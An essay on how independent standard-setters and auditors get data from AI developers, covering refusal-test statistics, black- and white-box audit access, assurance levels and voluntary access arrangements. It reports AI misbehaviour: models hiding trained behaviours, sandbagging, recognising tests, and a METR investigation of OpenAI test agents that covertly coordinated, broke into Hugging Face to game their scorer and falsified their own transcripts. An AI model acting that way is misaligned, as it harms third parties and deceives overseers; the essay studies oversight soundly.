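In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet "independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development". The question didn't specify who would write the standards or who would be independent of whom.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, published a poll that came closer to the question of acceptable risk. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 adults who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, and technology companies came fourth. Among the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do, technology companies came first.

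None of these questions separated measuring a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. Someone who chose "independent experts" may have wanted them to run the nerve agent test, set its pass mark, or both.

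## What data a standard-setter needs

An evaluator needs a model and a list of requests to run the nerve agent test. Setting the pass mark also requires knowing how many people make such requests, how they disguise them, and how much a real answer would help a poisoner. Developers hold most of this information. Premise 5 in the argument for expert authorship is that independent experts need such data to write better standards. Whether that's true depends on the type of data and standard.

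Upstream information concerns how a company built and tested a model. It includes test outputs, versions of the model without safeguards, model internals, training records and most records of company decisions. Downstream information, which includes usage logs and incident reports, concerns what happens when people use the model.

### Upstream information

Writing a good standard for refusals requires a large sample of the model's outputs, because summary figures can leave out what the tester counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2. Of 328 test prompts, four produced at least one response that was more harmful than a refusal. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and didn't publish how many of those were harmful. The failure rate was therefore 1.2% per prompt,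 but anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2% per response, which is the unit users receive. A standard that allowed failures of up to 0.5% would fail this model if it counted prompts, but might pass it if it counted responses.

To decide how strong a model's safeguards must be, a standard-setter needs to know what the model can do without them. Suppose two models both refuse 999 nerve agent requests in 1,000. With safeguards off, the first repeats what is in any chemistry library, while the second corrects the mistakes that would stop most poisoners. The same refusal rate could be adequate for the first model and dangerously low for the second. Charnock and colleagues list two ways to test what a model can do without safeguards: letting evaluators query a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse, and letting them switch off the filters that screen requests and answers.

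Standards for layered safeguards need tests of each layer. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and the model behind it fails to refuse 1%. If the failures are independent, both layers fail on one harmful request in 10,000, but if the same disguised requests get past both, the figure is one in 100. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the higher figure as the safe bound unless there is evidence of independence. An evaluator who sees only the combined system can't tell which layer stopped a request, so she can't tell whether the second layer adds anything.

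Standard-setters need training records for several kinds of standards. A rule that applies above 10^26 computing operations, like California's, depends on records of computing use. A rule about removing dangerous material from training data requires an estimate of how much got past the filters. Writing ethics standards may require knowing who rated the model's answers during training, since an unrepresentative group of raters can pass on its biases.

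A standard-setter needs records of company decisions to write a standard on when to release a model. Such a standard might require a senior safety officer to approve each release, but that would achieve little at a company where executives routinely overrule the officer or shorten the tests. Testing OpenAI's models, for example, could not have revealed that its executives were reportedly dismissing safety warnings. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare release checklists and decision records with what staff say in interviews.

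### Black-box and white-box access

An evaluator with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also covers the model's internals, including the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while answering) and the gradients (which show how small changes would affect the result). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.

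Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the best-known case for going further than black-box access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly had only that. The argument was roughly this:

1. A model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter.
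2. Their guesses can miss rare triggers, such as a phrase that switches on a hidden behaviour.
3. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.
4. Auditors with white-box access can search for failures more systematically, inspect how the model represents a subject, and train it further to see whether abilities it seems to lack come back.
5. So an audit that needs a high level of scrutiny should include white-box access.

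Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. With black-box access, she can compare its answers to users who state their politics, but her questions might not reveal a difference. With white-box access, she can check whether the user's politics can be read from the model's activations. If not, the model has no obvious way to tailor its answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for reading activations were imperfect.

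"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (2024) argues for "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested, for example, can spend her time on something else.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) put more weight on the advantages of black-box access. It called such access the minimum for an informative audit, and noted that auditors can easily query a system many times and that the results show how the system would behave in practice. Those results have become a less reliable guide to behavior in practice, because many models can now tell tests from real use.

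Later experiments support a weaker version of Casper's conclusion. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and not to confess when asked. They then gave an AI investigator different tools and let it make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, which was black-box. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it on those trained most strongly not to confess.

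This suggests that seeing more doesn't always help. The investigator often had trouble separating useful signals from noise, though a stronger investigator might do better. The best black-box tool also required more access than a chat user has, because it made the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. None of the white-box tools involved further training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that queries alone didn't reliably reveal models that hid their abilities, and that access allowing further training helped more.

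A standard for audits should list what the auditor must be able to do, such as switch off filters or train the model on new examples, because the labels "white-box" and "grey-box" are ambiguous. Casper and colleagues classed further training as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class most of it as grey-box.

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, since a stolen model could end up with a competitor or a criminal. Casper and colleagues proposed three protections: interfaces that let auditors run tests without copying the weights, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and contracts with penalties. They added that employees may pose a greater risk of leaking know-how than auditors do, because developers regularly hire from one another. Researchers in other fields have handled similar problems. The Health Effects Institute's team, for example, reanalysed confidential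 health records.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

The figure of 3,000 clean requests for a limit of 1 in 1,000 comes from a general rule that is easy to derive. If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, its chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

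If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A claim that the rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 tests without a failure, and a claim that it is below 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

A model with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. Drug regulation already relies on this rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a side effect doesn't appear in a drug's trials, regulatory requirements call for setting the upper limit on its risk at 3 divided by the number of patients.

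Large tests take a long time to grade. If an expert spent two minutes on each answer, 300,000 answers would take her 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. An AI grader would be much faster, but if it missed half of the harmful answers, the bound after a test in which it found none would double to 6/n.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and they rarely are. Test-writers often take one scenario and reword it many times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. Suppose a 3,000-request test consists of 120 scenarios with 25 versions each, and the correlation is 0.1. The divisor is then 3.4, so the test is worth only about 880 independent requests. A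 clean run supports a failure rate below roughly 1 in 290, not 1 in 1,000. (The correction is approximate.)

By the same reasoning, an expert who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has run only one independent trial. To get a second, someone else has to start from scratch.

### Usage logs and incident reports

The 3/n rule holds only for requests like those in the test. Suppose a model refuses every plainly worded request but answers 2% of disguised ones. A test of 3,000 plain requests finds no failures and seems to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If half of real attackers disguise their requests, the true rate is 1 in 100. A test of 3,000 requests with the same mix as real attacks would have produced about 30 failures.

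Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks (published sets of test requests with a scoring method) with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity score of about 0.18 with one another but only 0.06 with the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but not whether they represent attacks, because most of the real users weren't attacking anything. Testing that would require a large collection of real attack attempts. Kaur could not find a public one and considers it a higher priority than bigger benchmarks. Developers may already have such a collection in their usage logs.

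Standard-setters can also use usage logs to work out how many dangerous answers a limit would permit. If users make 5 million dangerous requests a year, a limit of 1 in 100,000 permits 50 answers. The logs also show how many chemistry students the model turned away because of strict limits. Standards on how a chatbot should treat a distressed user may need logs of whole conversations, because harm can build up over weeks and a test of single requests would miss it.

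A standard-writer can usually work from summary counts without reading anyone's chats. For the nerve agent standard, they would need to know only how many dangerous requests users made in a year, what share used each kind of disguise, and how often each kind worked. Company staff could produce these counts, and an outside team could check a sample in a secure room. The counts would still miss tricks that nobody has tried yet and disguised requests that the company failed to recognise.

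Incident reports help fill that gap, because they can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. They can also expose a bad test when combined with usage logs. Suppose a test supports a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, and users make 2 million relevant requests in the next three months. If the test was sound, there should be at most about 20 failures. If investigators confirm 60, the test probably left out something that real users do.

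A low number of incident reports is much weaker evidence, because a poisoner who gets a recipe won't report it. Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients. In their guidance, they advise against using those reports to calculate how common a side effect is, and favour the 3/n rule instead.

Companies also keep changing their models after release. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version and use, and require checks on incidents and real-world use to continue afterwards. A standard that requires only a test before release leaves out what people learn about the model later.

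### Tests that models recognise or have already seen

Even a test that resembles real use can mislead if the model can tell that it is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors.

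Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other dangerous tasks. Suspicion could have made it more careful, or it could have become suspicious when the danger was obvious. The effect wasn't systematic. One model decided it was probably in a simulated test, guessed the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model that seemed to recognise the test.

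An evaluator with access to a model's activations may be able to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it did with real users. Evaluators also need real transcripts to measure how well a model recognises tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that transcripts from other companies' models distort the result, and they recommend using transcripts from the same family of models, which its developer is best placed to supply.

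Leaked test questions can also make a model look safer than it is. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which can include published test questions. Suppose 60% of a benchmark's requests have leaked, and the model has learned to refuse all of those but refuses only 95% of new ones. It will score 98%, so its failure rate will look like 2% instead of 5%.

If a standard-setter publishes its test requests, developers can train on them, perhaps by accident, but if it keeps them secret, nobody else can check that they are fair. Kaur suggests that independent bodies should hold collections of test requests under controlled access. Such a body could publish its method and some retired examples while keeping the current requests private. With developers' training records, it could check whether any current requests had leaked.

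### AI Assurance Levels

An auditor's access limits how reliable an audit's conclusion can be. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence each audit deserves. Each higher level includes the access of the level below it and adds more.

| Level | Typical access | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
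|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks or months with black-box access to several versions, filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skilful prompting to reveal, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months of grey-box access, with samples of training logs, past incidents, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
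| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years of white-box access to all models, with training data and the right to examine any process | Deception that involves sabotaged monitoring, collusion or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

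At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for what she can't test. She might report that she found no sign of dangerous cyberattack skills in three weeks of testing, but that is weak evidence about the company's other models. At AAL-2, she relies mainly on direct evidence and repeats some of the company's own tests. This should be enough to catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not a company determined to deceive her. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

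Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In setting dates for the top two levels, they assumed that large investments would start soon. Those dates may be optimistic, because many of the co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits or benefit from the investment.

The levels matter to a standard-setter because a rule is of little use if the audit can't detect violations. A ban on secret training runs needs an AAL-3 audit, since an AAL-2 auditor could easily miss such a run. If a company in the White House accord gives its external auditor only a few weeks of black-box access and some documents, the audit will reach AAL-1 at best, no matter how distinguished the auditor is.

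### Whether the science is ready

Sceptics could still object that evaluation science is too immature to support standards, and there is good evidence for their view. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Those in industry said that their own safety evaluations relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five interviews can't show what the whole industry does, but the finding is significant because these developers build benchmarks themselves. One developer had found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm in mental health. The paper also cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks. For 94% of them, the developers disclosed uncertainty about how to label some of their own items.

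*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they state which kind of test recognition was measured.

Kaur argues that benchmarks are informative about some claims and useless for others, and that arithmetic usually shows which. Kaur checked eight popular sets of test prompts, the largest with 2,100. A model that fails on 1% of requests has less than a 5% chance of handling 299 independent requests without a failure, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, meeting the same threshold takes 2,995 requests, more than any of the sets contains. Kaur notes that medicine had a similar problem when drug companies treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Regulators responded by requiring trials large enough to support the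 claims.

On this view, immaturity is a reason to start with standards for reporting. Kaur reviewed nine public documents in which developers described their safety tests, and found only one measurement that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. A standard could require both figures, along with the unit of counting and the number of reworded versions. It could also require companies to publish any disagreement among experts about what counts as harm. An expert body could write such a standard without confidential data, so premise 5 is too strong as it stands. The premise is much more plausible for thresholds, which depend on how people use a model and what it can do without safeguards.

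The hardest cases are rare catastrophes. Suppose a model's failure rate is one of two values, one twice the other, and both are below about 1 in 70,000 requests. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 tests without a failure can't halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one. For such harms, Kaur would require other evidence instead of bigger benchmarks.

A well-calibrated attack could supply some of the data a standard-setter needs. Suppose a red team's method detects a dangerous ability in 90% of models known to have it and falsely reports it in 10% of models known to lack it. If the team tries the method on a new model and finds nothing, the odds that the model has the ability fall by a factor of nine, so a 50% suspicion drops to 10%. By Kaur's calculation, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests. But if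 the method succeeded against 90% of safe and dangerous models alike, finding nothing would not change the odds.

The calculation works only if somebody has measured those percentages on reference models whose abilities they already know. Developers routinely build such models, but according to Kaur they almost never publish how often their attacks on these models succeed.

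## Data that companies grant by choice

Developers already voluntarily share some of the data that standard-setters need. The company decides who sees what, for how long, and often what they can publish. Outsiders have learned important things through such access, but they have also unknowingly worked with faulty data for months. The longest record of both comes from social media.

### Social Science One

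In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's quiz app. Facebook then restricted researchers' access to its data, but it also agreed to Social Science One, a project planned by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. A small group of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, find out what data Facebook held, and decide which datasets other researchers should get. Those researchers could publish without Facebook's approval, and charitable foundations would pay for their work.

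The plan protected the right to publish, but Facebook took nearly two years to deliver the data, mostly because of arguments about privacy. During the delay, the foundations threatened to pull out. The main dataset, released in February 2020, covered about 38 million web links shared on Facebook. It included estimates of how many people had seen, clicked on and shared each link, broken down by age, country and, for Americans, political leaning. Facebook added random noise to the counts so that nobody could identify individual users.

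In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the dataset with a report Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed content, and found that the numbers didn't match. Facebook then admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, the ones whose political leaning it couldn't estimate. It blamed a technical error and apologised. By then researchers had been using the data for a year and a half.

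The missing users were probably less interested in politics than the rest, so the error could easily have distorted results. Suppose 6% of the links that politically active users see come from unreliable sites, compared with 2% for everyone else. If the two groups are the same size and see the same number of links, the true figure is 4%, but researchers with data on only the first group would report 6%. A larger sample of that group wouldn't correct the error.

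There is no evidence that Facebook did this deliberately. But researchers had little chance of noticing the gap from the dataset alone, and Giglietto found it only because Facebook had published a second set of figures.

### The 2020 election studies

Meta, then called Facebook, also worked with academics on a study of the 2020 US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team. Meta's staff handled the raw data and ran the analyses. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their hypotheses in advance, and had the final say over the content of the papers. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds.

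The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Three described experiments on users who had agreed to take part, with roughly 23,000 Facebook users in each:

- Some users got a feed in order of posting time instead of the one chosen by Meta's algorithm. They spent much less time on the platform and saw more political and untrustworthy content.
- Others stopped seeing posts that friends had reshared. They saw less political news, including from untrustworthy sources, and ended up knowing less about current events.
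- A third group saw about a third less content from people and pages that shared their politics.

None of these changes had a detectable effect on political polarisation over three months. The fourth paper used data on 208 million American users and found that conservatives and liberals saw largely different political news. Most stories that Meta's fact-checkers rated false had a mainly conservative audience.

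The project also had an outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it shouldn't be a model for future collaborations. The academics were free to answer their questions honestly, but they relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and how the platform worked, so they couldn't be sure they knew which questions to ask.

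In September 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the 2020 US election, some of which changed how its algorithm ranked news. They estimated that these changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. The feed experiment ran from late September to late December 2020, so for part of that time it compared the chronological feed with a temporarily altered algorithm instead of the usual one.

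A rough calculation suggests how much difference this could make. In the experiment, the chronological feed showed Facebook users about two-thirds more untrustworthy content than the algorithm did. If the emergency measures had cut such content by 24% throughout, the chronological feed would have shown only about 28% more than the ordinary algorithm (1.69 × 0.76 ≈ 1.28). The algorithm would still look better than the chronological feed, but by much less. (Bagchi and colleagues didn't define untrustworthy content in quite the same way as the experiment, so this is only an illustration.)

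Andrew Guess and his co-authors, who had run the experiment, stood by their findings and replied that their paper had warned that results might differ under another version of the algorithm. The experiment correctly measured the feed that people had at the time, but most readers wanted to know about the feed that people normally have. Only Meta could say exactly how the two feeds differed.

### Testing models before release

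AI evaluators face a similar problem, because a developer can keep changing a model while outsiders test it. Charnock and colleagues warn that the version an evaluator receives a month before release may differ considerably from the one the public gets.

CAISI signed its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, covering major new models before and after release. Tests by CAISI and AISI have both been useful. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

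Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, which makes deeper access to the model less useful.

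Evaluators also get little information about the developer's own tests. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, an assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance has some value, but an evaluator can't verify it without seeing the internal results. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's public write-up of its GPT-5 evaluation that year.

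Two groups have tried to make such terms more predictable. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Access level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

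The AI Evaluator Forum's standard *AEF-1* (Stosz and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum conditions for evaluations, including "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is meant to test. It would also bar people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. Standards like this could save evaluators from negotiating every term, but a company can still offer less than the standard requires. Brundage and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees.

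A company can also refuse access altogether, or grant it to one evaluator and not another. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). People in Britain feared that only the US government would get to review frontier models. The day Semafor published the story, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed OpenAI's security incidents. Anthropic may have had good reasons for preferring one evaluator over the other.

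The American government also relies on companies' consent. TNW reports that the Trump administration cut a planned 90-day mandatory review of new models to a 30-day voluntary one. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials then decided to show the framework for these reviews only to participating companies. Secrecy might make it harder for companies outside the process to game the tests, but it also prevents outside experts from checking whether the tests are any good.

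METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in its earlier work with companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning, and review confidential evidence about how well each company could control its AI agents. Each company got a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR made public, but METR says no company had editorial control over the conclusions. These terms allowed METR to examine the same risk at four competitors at once.

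### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About a week after the news became public, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

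The agents were supposed to work separately on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Many of the tasks could not be solved by the intended method, and agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring their tasks so that they could fool the scorer.

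OpenAI didn't hand over all the relevant records at once, and METR's understanding of the attack changed as it got more of them.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What METR knew about their completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | They covered only about 30% of the relevant activity |
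| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They covered a bit over 90% of activity on the main message board |

METR estimated how much was missing from the transcripts by checking them against the message board. It picked 100 messages at random from the board, found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It could trace only three of the 15 messages. The sample was small (the 95% confidence interval for the share covered runs from about 4% to 48%), but it showed that METR was probably missing most of the attack. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. It put the true share slightly higher because the search had missed some matches.

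After the third visit, METR matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the transcripts. One miss in 100 gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the share of messages from missing agents. Some of the matched transcripts had gaps, so they covered a smaller share of the activity. Giglietto had found Facebook's missing users in a similar way, by comparing two sources that should have agreed. Evaluators can't make such checks if a company gives them only one source.

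The extra records changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. It found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases it saw were small tests that were easy to spot, but it might have missed more skilful forgeries.

METR still couldn't investigate everything it wanted to, because OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The investigation also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and how training had produced this behaviour. A standard-setter would probably want to know about these more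 than about anything METR was allowed to examine, because they bear most directly on what developers should do differently.

METR also couldn't question the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's records, so it had to request each dataset and rely on OpenAI staff to explain how they had compiled it. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction.

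The volume of data created a problem that better terms wouldn't have solved. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), so METR had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attackers. They missed data and sometimes interpreted what they read too charitably. One reported that an agent had tried to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project, but didn't make clear that the agent had given it a deceptively innocent label. METR couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had lied to it, although it found no specific case.

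OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased others. But METR could publish a general account of the terms, and it opened the report by stating that OpenAI hadn't removed anything important to METR's conclusions except where noted. This compromise is useful because it tells readers whether the investigators think the missing material matters.

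METR was unusually open about depending on good relationships with companies and not wanting to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns affected its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. The earlier inequality about auditors' incentives applies here too, even though OpenAI wasn't paying, because a company can still decline to invite an evaluator back, and an organisation that studies frontier models can't do much without access to them.

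### Embedded evaluators and the right to publish

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. This could help with the problem Wagner identified at Meta, because an evaluator who can search internal documents and talk to engineers over several months is more likely to discover records that she didn't know existed. She might also hear that staff are worried about a safeguard, which she wouldn't find in any dataset.

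Anthropic's Dario Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But a month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. According to Radar Digital's summary of the story, Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protected confidential information.

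The companies' main worry was that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees watch evaluators at work, and another was to stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both could reduce leaks, but they would make evaluations worse. An engineer is less likely to admit that a safety test was rushed if a colleague is taking notes. Limiting evaluators to one company at a time would make it harder to compare developers, and a standard-setter needs to know how the best developer's safeguards differ from the worst's to judge what level of protection is achievable.

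Trade secrets and safety information overlap. Details of how a company trained a model may be commercially valuable and may also explain why the model behaves dangerously. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Kalkar and colleagues suggest sending disputes over access to an arbitrator whose decisions are binding. The company could propose a less sensitive substitute for the data an evaluator requested, but the arbitrator would decide whether it was good enough.

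Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It argues that it can't make all its safety evidence public, because some would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the confidential material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

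Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the Hugging Face attack, has raised an objection to relying on this kind of arrangement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is premature to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" when there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies don't make standardised claims about this that an auditor could simply check. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

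1. An audit works well when experts already agree on what to measure and what counts as passing.
2. Experts don't yet agree on either for the risk of losing control of AI.
3. They can reach agreement only by examining and criticising one another's evidence.
4. They can't do that if the evidence stays with a few evaluators who report only their judgement.
5. So companies should make evidence about risk public, instead of relying mainly on trusted evaluators to vouch for them.

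The argument is strong when applied to standard-setting. If METR reports that a company's monitoring of its agents is adequate, that may be all a customer needs to know, but someone writing a standard for such monitoring needs to know what it caught, what it missed and how much it cost. Step 4 doesn't require publishing everything, though. A group of experts bound by confidentiality could criticise one another's work on the most dangerous evidence, such as tests involving weapons, as long as the group included people with different views. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for secrecy, because disclosure would mainly harm the company, while everyone bears the risk.

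### The case for voluntary access

The most obvious advantage of voluntary access is speed. METR's team was at OpenAI's offices the evening the two organisations reached an agreement, and published its report four weeks later. A court order or a new law would have taken much longer, and by then the engineers who remembered the details might have moved to other work.

Cooperation also seems to increase with experience. METR had worked with developers for more than three years before four of them gave it access to their internal models in early 2026. OpenAI invited the Hugging Face investigators back twice, collected a much larger set of transcripts after they complained about gaps, and raised the limits on how fast they could analyse the data. A company under a legal order might have handed over only what the order listed and let its lawyers answer the questions.

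Voluntary access has produced findings critical of the companies that granted it. In 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. It gave METR confidential material to check this, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the claim. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and, according to METR, found several new weaknesses. Later, outside testing also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

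These examples show that evaluators who depend on a company's consent sometimes say things the company doesn't want to hear. They can't show how often companies refuse access, or offer it on terms that no serious evaluator would accept, because a refusal by either side rarely leads to a report.

Economic theory suggests that refusals shouldn't be a problem for long. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that buyers who know a seller is hiding something should assume the worst, which gives most sellers a reason to reveal what they know. Suppose four AI companies would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on an honest safety evaluation. If none of them allows one, the public can only assume that each deserves the average, 60. The company with 90 gains by allowing an evaluation. The average for the other three then falls to 50, so the company with 70 allows one too. That leaves an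 average of 40, which gives the company with 50 a reason to follow. Only the lowest-scoring company still refuses, and the public can infer that its score is the lowest.

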